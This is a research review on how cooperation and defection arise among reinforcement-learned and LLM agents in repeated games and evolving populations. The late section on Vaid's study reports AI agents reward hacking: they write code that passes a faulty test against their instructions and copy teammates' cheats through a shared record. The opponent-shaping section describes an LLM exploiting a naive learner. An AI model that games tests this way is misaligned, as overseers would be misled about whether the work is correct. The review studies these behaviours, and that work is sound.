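Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) present the less computationally demanding method in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. They assume that a partner is more likely to choose an action that it expects to give a higher payoff. If the partner helps agent 1 in one round, agent 1 should therefore help the partner in later rounds. This raises the partner's payoff from helping, so the partner will help more often. By the same reasoning, agent 1 should hurt the partner after a harmful move.

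The training rule expresses this through *advantages*. A player's advantage in a round is the payoff that follows its move minus the payoff it could expect on average from that position. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the player's own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k.$$

The sum covers agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, and the discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight. It measures how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far. $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage in the current round, which measures whether the current move helps or hurts the partner. The constant β sets the strength of the added term, and β = 0 gives naive training. The product of the two signs determines what the added term does:

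| Agent 1's earlier rounds | Effect of the current move on the partner | Added term makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| went well | helps | more likely |
| went well | hurts | less likely |
| went badly | helps | less likely |
| went badly | hurts | more likely |

In an example with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values for the prisoner's dilemma, defecting now has an advantage of 1 for agent 1 and −3 for its partner. If the discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages is 2, the total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (−3) = −1.7, and training makes defecting less likely. If the sum is −2, the total is 3.7, and training makes defecting more likely. Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate after good treatment and defect after bad treatment, although tit-for-tat is not built into the rule.

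Duque and colleagues proved that the added term is zero if the two agents are already at a Nash equilibrium. This keeps the method from disturbing a cooperative equilibrium, but mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the term alone would not get two agents that always defect to cooperate. A cooperative starting point may therefore matter.

The rule also requires the partner's payoffs during training, though not when the finished model plays. A developer who trains both players has these payoffs, but a deployed agent learning among strangers usually would not. *CoopEval* (2026) also objects that approaches that rely on training cooperative agents work only if users and model providers choose to deploy those agents.

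### How the trained agents fare

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B in eight training runs per game. In half of the training games, the model played an earlier version of itself instead of its current version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against defectors, they lost a little in the first round and then defected. The other two games produced these average payoffs per round:

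| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two aligned agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Aligned agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Aligned agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

"Aligned" here refers only to the training method. A greedy agent earns much less against aligned agents than aligned agents earn with each other, so a single greedy mutant could not invade. Aligned agents would do better than greedy ones once they made up about 2% of a mixed population in Split No-Comm and 10% in Trust-and-Split. The Trust-and-Split figure is close to the 11% that TFT needs in the ten-round donation game. These thresholds assume that agents learn only by copying successful strategies.

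The last row matters for neutral drift, which lets unconditional cooperators spread among TFT agents. Aligned agents seem to exploit unconditional cooperators, so selection might remove the cooperators from a population of aligned agents. But some of this exploitation comes from failed training runs. In both Trust-and-Split and Split No-Comm, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those runs treated cooperators as the greedy agents did, the six successful Trust-and-Split agents averaged about 43 points and their cooperative partners about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same correction still leaves the aligned agents ahead, by about 131 to 114.

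Prompting worked less well than training. When the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game, it roughly followed the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated less robustly than the trained agents in the other two games.

The most informative test repeated the GPT-OSS-120B experiment with a frozen aligned agent as the partner. The same selfish training that had produced greedy agents in self-play now taught the learner to cooperate, because cooperating earned it more. Naive reinforcement learning can therefore lead a language model to cooperate if its partner reliably reciprocates. Self-play provided no such partner, because both models were changing in the same way.

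### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured the average payoffs over three runs:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

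Only the added term was necessary in every game. Without it, all runs turned greedy, even though the models still practised against earlier versions of themselves. That practice mattered most in Split No-Comm, while the group comparison mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where conversation and hidden hands make payoffs noisier.

When β, which sets the strength of the added term, was too large, some agents learned to make their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers therefore chose the smallest β that reliably kept training away from greedy play.

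The failed runs seem to have broken down because the probabilities that the software computed when generating text stopped matching those it computed during training. This led to poor updates, and the models' language and formatting deteriorated. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. The positive results come from only one model family, in two-player games.

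### Cooperation through varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate without giving them access to their partners' payoffs. They trained small recurrent networks on a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the standard donation game (b = 2, c = 1), played for 100 rounds. Half of each agent's games were against another learner, and the other half were against random fixed strategies that responded to the last round. Agents had to infer which kind of partner they had from its moves.

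The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods the researchers tried. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies, and it learned to adapt to its partner during a game. This made it vulnerable to extortion. When they froze it and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to take the larger share. They then trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation, first within a game and then through changes to the weights.

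Having varied partners made a difference here, whereas using earlier versions of the same model as partners did not in Piche and colleagues' experiments. Earlier versions may be too similar to each other, although the two studies also used different models and games. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to work for language models, which already adapt within a conversation, but they did not test it on them.

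Weis and colleagues also saw learned cooperation disappear. Pairs of extortioners trained with A2C, a standard method and one of the two used, first moved towards cooperation, but some fell back to mutual defection as the same training continued. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The agents in each pair trained only against each other at that stage, so the experiment does not show whether regularly training with other partners would have prevented the collapse.

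### Shaping another model's learning

A learner can also use its influence to exploit others. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with Gemma-2-2b-it, the small model that Tennant and colleagues had trained with moral rewards. Two naive learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting against each other, earning 1 point each per round.

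The researchers then replaced one naive learner with a *shaper*. The remaining naive learner updated its weights after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after 100. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of all the outcomes, so it could learn how its moves affected the other model's later behaviour. After training, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and the naive learner 0.10, far less than it would have earned from mutual defection.

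The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held its cooperation at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In this setting, starting out more cooperative made a partner easier to exploit. The shaper cut back faster against such partners, and those that first cooperated about 75% of the time finished with 0.01 points a round, compared with 0.07 for those that began at 25%.

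The same method could also produce cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the most, both models cooperated in every run and the naive learner earned 2.86. The naive learner's payoffs were unchanged, so one suitably rewarded agent was enough to lead a selfish learner to cooperate. They had also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but that would have moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

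### Penalties for being exploited

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) changed the reward in a different way. Their method, SEPO, subtracts penalties from a model's payoff if hostile opponents can exploit the model, if it colludes with partners, or if it harms others outside the game. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with about 4 billion parameters on examples of expert play, then trained them with SEPO against scripted opponents.

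In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra payoff that hostile opponents took from Qwen fell from 5.0 to 3.1 after fine-tuning and to 1.25 after SEPO. Gemma's figure hardly changed. In Arumugam and colleagues' tables, which cover two models and four types of game, exploitation rose after fine-tuning in four cases and fell in the other four, although the researchers write that fine-tuning consistently makes models easier to exploit. The largest rise was for Gemma in the negotiation game, from 0.06 to 6.03, and the figure fell to 0.14 after SEPO.

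One of their failures shows how quickly further training can undo robustness. In a simplified form of poker, hostile opponents had no advantage over Qwen after 75 steps of SEPO, but by the end of the same training run the opponents' advantage was 0.85, higher than before any training. Poker involves no cooperation, so this is not direct evidence about a cooperative disposition, but it shows that a model can lose resistance to exploitation while still training on a reward meant to preserve it.

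### The robust agent was frozen

Piche and colleagues trained a reciprocal agent, stopped its learning, and let a selfish learner adapt to it. Duque and colleagues had also tested their small networks as fixed policies. These tests show that others cannot easily exploit the finished agent, but not whether it would keep its disposition if it kept learning from its own payoffs.

No published experiment seems to have continued selfish training on a language model after Advantage Alignment. Researchers who later worked on language models have mostly studied other questions. Liu and colleagues compared cooperation across released training stages, and Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, kept the other players fixed in their main comparison across games. *Same Method, Different Task* (November 2026) still described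 mixed-motive games mainly as a way to evaluate models, and proposed training models in them.

The closest evidence concerns other trained behaviours. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reviews findings that later fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the new data are harmless. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that training Qwen and Llama models for competitive success in sales, elections and social media increased misaligned behaviour in nine of ten cases. Neither result concerns reciprocity, which differs from most safety behaviour because it can raise an agent's own payoff.

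Theory suggests that reciprocity might last longer for that reason. If cooperating is the best response to an aligned agent, two copies of that agent should be close to a Nash equilibrium, and neither would gain much by learning to defect under selfish training. But selfish learning can still make reciprocators too forgiving, and their response to defectors can still drift if they never meet any, as described in earlier sections. Cooperation could therefore look unchanged for a long time while the agents became easier to exploit.

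Researchers could test this directly by starting from a successful aligned agent, setting β to 0, and letting copies continue training on their own payoffs. They would need to insert defections at regular intervals to see whether the copies still reciprocate. They could then repeat the test with a greedy learner as the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would take little compute, since each of Piche and colleagues' training runs took about six hours on a single H100 graphics processor.

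## Selection among language-model agents: copying, replacement and new generations

A population of agents can change while each agent's weights stay fixed. A user whose assistant does badly may switch to another model or copy a colleague's prompt, and a developer may retire a prompt that earned little and reuse one that earned more. Successful behaviour then becomes more common, as in the population models of the earlier sections. Researchers have simulated this process with language models, and their experiments differ mainly in what a successful agent passes on, which may be advice, a whole prompt, a strategy, or only the choice of model and a general instruction.

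### Advice passed down in a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each and paired them at random for 12 rounds. In each pair, the donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so they could not reciprocate directly. But each donor saw what share the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what share the recipient's partner in that turn had given the time before, and so on for up to three steps.

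After the last round of each generation, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own modified version. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models from 2024. Vallinder and Hughes compare each change of generation to users replacing assistants that do worse than their peers' assistants, or to providers changing the prompt or base model of underperforming agents.

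Agents that give little keep more, so they should end up richest unless donors give less to them. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose and then fell sharply in several runs. In the best run of each model, donations grew by about 4.4% a generation for Claude and 1.2% for Gemini, and shrank by about 1.7% for GPT-4o.

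Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity. That would resemble the threshold share that TFT needs among defectors, but even if initial generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would be the three most generous at the start one time in ten.

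In another version, donors could also spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude's populations became somewhat richer and almost never used the option. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Selection may not be the only cause of these trends, because each newcomer's strategy is the model's own revision of the survivors' advice. If Claude tends to revise donations upwards and GPT-4o tends to revise them downwards, donations in their populations would diverge even if survivors were chosen at random. In the best runs, Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, and GPT-4o's were often less generous.

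Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran the missing control, though in an experiment on arithmetic. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, earned money for each answer. Each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents were never told the payment rule or their results. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, where two random agents were replaced each round and success did not matter, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The control's rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half as large as the market's. Without the control, the market's entire rise would have looked like the result of selection.

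Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a market that charged for every token of output but did not penalize mistakes. Output halved, and accuracy fell to 10% because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Cooperation could disappear in the same way. If a model takes longer to decide whom to trust than to defect, an operator who selects agents by cost might select for defection without measuring it.

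### Written strategies in a Moran process

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in each of three prompt styles. "Default" described the game directly, "Refine" also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and "Prose" disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, players scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0.

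Twelve agents then competed in a Moran process. Each agent inherited an attitude and drew a random strategy of that attitude for every match. The process stopped when all 12 had the same attitude. Populations started either with four agents of each attitude or with eight aggressive agents and two with each of the other two attitudes. In some conditions, noise flipped 10% of moves.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, from the lowest to the highest of the three prompt styles:

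| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13–19 | 16–28 | 35–66 | 59–63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16 | 15–37 | 36–50 | 41–61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23 | 24–29 | 12–59 | 60–64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24 | 20–40 | 24–65 | 61–77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27 | 31–36 | 36–62 | 63–70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12 | 14–31 | 22–46 | 52–66 |
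| If payoffs had no effect | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

The last row is the benchmark, because an attitude that earns the same as the others takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. Without noise, aggression was always less likely to take over than this benchmark.

In GPT-4o's highest result, aggression won 66% of the time, about the same as its starting share in a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. With the Default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, while cooperative ones averaged only 1.55 against them. Cooperative strategies made up for this by earning 3 points a round with each other. Based on the published averages, every agent in this population would earn about 21.4 points a round in total from its 11 partners, so no attitude had an advantage at the start. In the same starting population,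 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive agents would earn only 16.6 points and the others 20 or more, and aggression won 36% of the time.

Noise raised the number of aggressive wins in nearly every condition with an equal start. Willis and colleagues suggest that it lets aggressive agents pass off exploitation as accident. But much of the effect is probably due to noise making payoffs more alike, which gives chance more influence over who wins. With GPT-4o's Refine strategies and an equal start, noise reduced cooperative agents' earnings advantage over aggressive ones from 13% to 5%. Aggressive wins rose from 19% to 28%, still below the benchmark.

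Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clear exception. With noise, its aggressive strategies won 40% of runs from an equal start with the Prose prompt. From an aggressive majority, also with noise, they won 77% with the Prose prompt and 73% with the Refine prompt. These figures are too far above the benchmark to be sampling error, so selection favoured aggression in these cases. Zúñiga Bolívar counts only the 77% and 73% as above the starting share of two thirds, but the results table also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70% with the Prose prompt, which could be chance.

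### What held up in the newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar stated four hypotheses in advance. One was that newer models would keep their predecessors' cooperative bias. Zúñiga Bolívar concluded that they do, because with an equal start and no noise, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Another hypothesis was that providers would differ, and they did. With the Default prompt, aggression won 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other three models.

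The prediction that better reasoning would make aggressive strategies more competitive was only partly correct. Asking a model to refine its strategies narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs for all four models, but the other prompts had no consistent effect. The last prediction was that newer models would handle noise better. Noise reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative wins by 6 points on average, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this difference could be due to chance.

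The count of 10 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, and the rarity of wins by aggression is the firmer result. Cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically in most combinations, since both usually start by cooperating and then respond to the partner. Which of the two took over was therefore often close to chance. In seven of the ten cases, cooperation led by 8 points or less, which is within sampling error for 500 runs.

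Aggressive strategies can take over a population and still mostly cooperate with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined aggressive strategies earn 2.43 points a round against each other, so a population made up entirely of them would cooperate most of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's Default aggressive strategies earn 1.23, which is close to mutual defection.

The comparison between providers was also flawed because each provider's own model had turned its strategies into code, so coding skill could have affected the results. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on four Chinese models, used GPT-5.4 Mini to code all the strategies. With the Default prompt and an equal start, aggression won between 1% (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of runs. Cooperation was the most common outcome in only 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 when a different model did the coding. Because the count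 changed this much with the coding model, it is weak evidence about the dispositions of the models being tested.

### Tournaments with a shorter future

In those experiments, the models wrote their strategies beforehand. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) had models choose every move in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The prompt gave the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the history of the match. Each tournament started with two copies of every strategy and model, 24 agents in all, and ran for five phases. Between phases, the number of copies of each strategy or model changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average.

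The chance of ending was 10%, 25% or 75%. With these payoffs, cooperating with grim trigger pays if

$$\delta > \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5,$$

and δ was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25 in the three conditions. Cooperation was therefore worthwhile in the first two and not in the third.

Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this closely, cooperating in 85% of its moves at a 10% chance of ending, 77% at 25%, and 2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% at the same three settings. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and the fifth phase consisted of 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat, which also defects on its first move. This is the simplest form of direct invasion, in which agents that almost always defect spread at the expense of one that cooperates almost unconditionally. The two models' average scores over the tournament were almost equal, at 2.21 and 2.17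 points a move. These averages don't reveal the takeover because Gemini's includes the last phases, when it had only other defectors left to play.

When the chance of ending was 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three and Gemini stayed at two. A program that estimates its partner's strategy and plays the best response won with seven copies. In a final tournament with the same chance of ending, three language models played each other, that program and a random player. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each cooperated in 96% of their moves and Gemini in 93%, but GPT-4o mini fell from four copies to three.

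In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies, but their rounding rule may explain it. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if its score is at least 12% above average, and loses one only if its score is at least 13% below. Rounding removes smaller advantages, so they don't build up from phase to phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

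### Hundreds of users copying each other

Cooperation does much worse when agents interact in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user told their assistant to act either collectively or selfishly, and the assistant played a strategy that its model had written for that instruction. In each of 2,000 generations, every user compared results with one other user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and instruction. The model and the instruction each also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

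The assistants played three games of 20 rounds, in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, each contributor gives up 1 point and the group shares 2. In the collective risk game, everyone gains 2 points if at least half contribute. In the common-pool game, players decide how heavily to harvest a resource that regrows. Over the last 100 generations, the averages were as follows, with welfare measured from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%):

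| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance differences between groups. Some groups of four consist entirely of collective assistants, which then earn so much that others copy them. The payoffs probably matter too. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back 0.5 points for each point it contributes in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss from contributing nearly doubles.

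Larger groups also weaken reciprocity. In the two-player experiments, an agent could punish a partner that defected. Here assistants saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so an assistant that stopped contributing punished everyone. This may be why selection usually disfavoured aggression in pairs but favoured selfishness in groups of 64, although Zúñiga Bolívar treats the difference as an open question.

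*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, evolved the prompts of 50 GPT-4o agents over 100 generations by copying and mutating them. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, following strategies written in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation survived in every language and every kind of network. It was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It fluctuated widely in complete networks, where every agent is connected to every other, and in star networks, where all connections run through one agent. French populations were the most volatile, and Hindi populations drifted towards defection.

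The swings in the complete network are the closest any of these experiments has come to the cycles the theory predicts, and the theory also assumes that everyone can meet everyone. More cooperative agents tended to earn more in most of the networks, but not in the complete network or the star. A cycle could produce that result, since cooperators do better in some phases and worse in others, but so could random swings. To tell which it was, one would have to check whether lenient prompts replaced reciprocal ones before each collapse.

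### Whether drift or cycles could have appeared

Drift and cycles can occur only if the population includes, or can produce, both lenient cooperators and defectors, and if lost strategies can return. The experiment must also last long enough, because a neutral takeover needs very roughly as many turnovers of the population as there are agents.

| Experiment | What agents inherit | New variants | Length | Drift or cycles possible? |
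|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice from all survivors | Every newcomer | 10 generations of 12 | Some drift, but little time for a cycle |
| Willis and colleagues, 12 agents, and its extensions | Attitude | None | Until one attitude remains | Drift between attitudes, no cycles |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Whole strategy | None, or one random player per phase | 5 phases of 24 | Hardly |
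| Willis and colleagues, 512 users | Model and instruction | 0.25% per choice | 2,000 generations | Yes, but only between instructions |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | Whole prompt | Mutated prompts | 100 generations of 50 | Yes |

Experiments that pass on only an attitude or an instruction rule out the most important kind of drift. Suppose one of the 25 cooperative strategies never retaliates. It scores as well as the others among cooperators, but it cannot spread, because every cooperative agent keeps drawing from the same 25. The population therefore cannot lose its readiness to retaliate the way a TFT population does when ALLC drifts in. Willis and colleagues chose this design to measure the typical behaviour that a prompt produces.

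The 512-user simulation has enough time and mutation for drift. Its selection is weak, because a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and the most successful possible peer only 73% of the time. But averages over 100 generations would hide any cycle shorter than that. Longer cycles seem unlikely in the public goods game with groups of four. The reported error of about one percentage point over 100 runs suggests that the runs differed by only about 10 points. Populations that alternated slowly between all-collective and all-selfish would have differed far more.

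Vallinder and Hughes point out that unconditional givers in the donor game can spread in this way and let free riders in. The Gemini runs in which cooperation rose and then crashed would fit this pattern, but a change in how newcomers revised the advice could also have caused the crashes.

Most of these experiments also start from a mixture, so they do not directly show whether an established cooperative population can resist a rare defector. For the Moran experiments, this can be calculated from the published payoffs. With GPT-4o's Default strategies, a single aggressive agent would replace 11 cooperative ones about 3% of the time, compared with 8% for a neutral mutant. A single cooperative agent would replace 11 aggressive ones about 9% of the time. If both kinds of mutant appeared rarely and equally often, the population would spend about 75% of its time cooperating. The same calculation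 gives more than 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Default prompt and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt. These estimates of time spent cooperating are probably too high because they leave out noise and drift towards leniency.

A better test would copy individual strategies, let the model write new variants, and add a control in which survivors are chosen at random. It would not need an unusual kind of mutation, because *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) shows that many patterns of mutation produce cycles among ALLC, ALLD and TFT.

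### Copying through a shared record

Behaviour can also spread without replacing any agents, when agents read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

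These experiments measure rule-breaking rather than defection in a repeated game. An agent loses nothing when a teammate cheats and has no partner to retaliate against, and high scores do not lead to more copies of an agent. The experiments are relevant here because they show how quickly one agent's behaviour can spread to others through text.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This overstates the effect of exposure, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents saw a cheat. In a later experiment that controlled the record's contents, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's 44% was largely due to a sentence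 in the instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

In the population models, a strategy spreads because it earns more or because it gets lucky. Vaid's agents also copied cheats that had failed. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A recorded cheat shows other agents a working method as well as what the system tolerates, so they can still copy the method after the cheat is rejected.

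The effect depended on what stayed in an agent's context. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had been shown an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated. Hu and colleagues similarly found that generosity mostly disappeared once agents lost the record of their generous companions. Replacing an agent may therefore remove a habit it picked up from others, as long as its successor does not read the same record.

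Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found no clear evidence that cheating spread from one ordinary team member to another, although the test had little chance of detecting it. A planted peer posted its message only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written the expected wrong answer into their code, compared with 20% of DeepSeek and Qwen agents and none of the Claude agents. The agents also seldom wrote to each other, posting only 11 messages across the 140 teams with a rule-breaking peer. Researchers studying contagion need to measure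 how agents behave before they have any contact with peers, or they may mistake a shared habit for copying.

In Vaid's experiments, honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective if they came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. After a single warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record had not labelled the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

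## Refusing to deal with defectors: visible dispositions and norm enforcement

The honest agents in Vaid's experiments could warn their teammates about a cheater, but they had no way to make it worse off. When agents need partners to produce anything, they can penalise a defector by refusing to deal with it. To refuse before the defector has gained anything, they have to recognise its disposition in advance.

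Economists have studied when such recognition protects cooperation, using models in which preferences evolve. An agent in these models inherits preferences instead of a fixed strategy, and it chooses the action that best satisfies them, given what it expects its partner to do. Selection acts only on the agent's material payoff, which may differ from what the agent wants. An AI agent would fit these models if its reward function counted part of its partner's gain, but its operator kept or retired it according to what the agent itself earned.

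### Preferences that partners can see

Güth and Yaari pioneered this approach in the early 1990s. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, explains it with a game in which two agents each choose how much effort to make. An agent that chooses effort x while its partner chooses y earns

$$w(x,y) = (10+ky)\,x - x^2.$$

Suppose k = −1/2, so that each agent's effort lowers the other's return, as when two people fish in the same lake. Two self-interested agents each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful mutant maximizes its own payoff minus half of its partner's, so it fishes harder. A partner that can see this does best by fishing a little less, and the mutant earns 16.02. Visible spite can therefore enter a population of self-interested agents.

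If k = 1/2 instead, each agent's effort raises the other's return, as in teamwork, and the same calculation favours generosity. Two self-interested agents earn 44.44 each. A generous mutant maximises its own payoff plus half its partner's, so it works harder. If the partner sees this, it works harder too, and the mutant earns 44.47. If the partner cannot see it, it keeps to its usual effort and the mutant earns only 43.75.

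A visible preference works as a commitment, because partners adjust to what the agent will predictably do. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's view of its own payoff, some amount of distortion benefits the agent when partners can see it. The useful distortion may be generous or spiteful, depending on the game, so making preferences visible does not guarantee cooperation.

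Hidden preferences cannot influence a partner in this way. Ely and Yilankaya (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that when agents meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, selection leads them to a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by material payoffs. In a one-shot donation game, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

Cooperation can gain a foothold among defectors even if agents only occasionally see each other's dispositions. A mutant that cooperates only when it knows for certain that its partner is of the same kind loses nothing to the defectors. It earns b − c whenever two mutants recognise each other, so it does better than the residents however rarely that happens. The handshake strategies in Knight and colleagues' simulations also gained from recognition, but they had to signal with their opening moves.

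The signal of a partner's disposition has to be reliable, though. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable, no matter how often agents receive it. An agent that often mistakes strangers for its own kind loses c each time, and while its kind is rare, nearly every agent it meets is a stranger.

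### Hidden preferences and assortment

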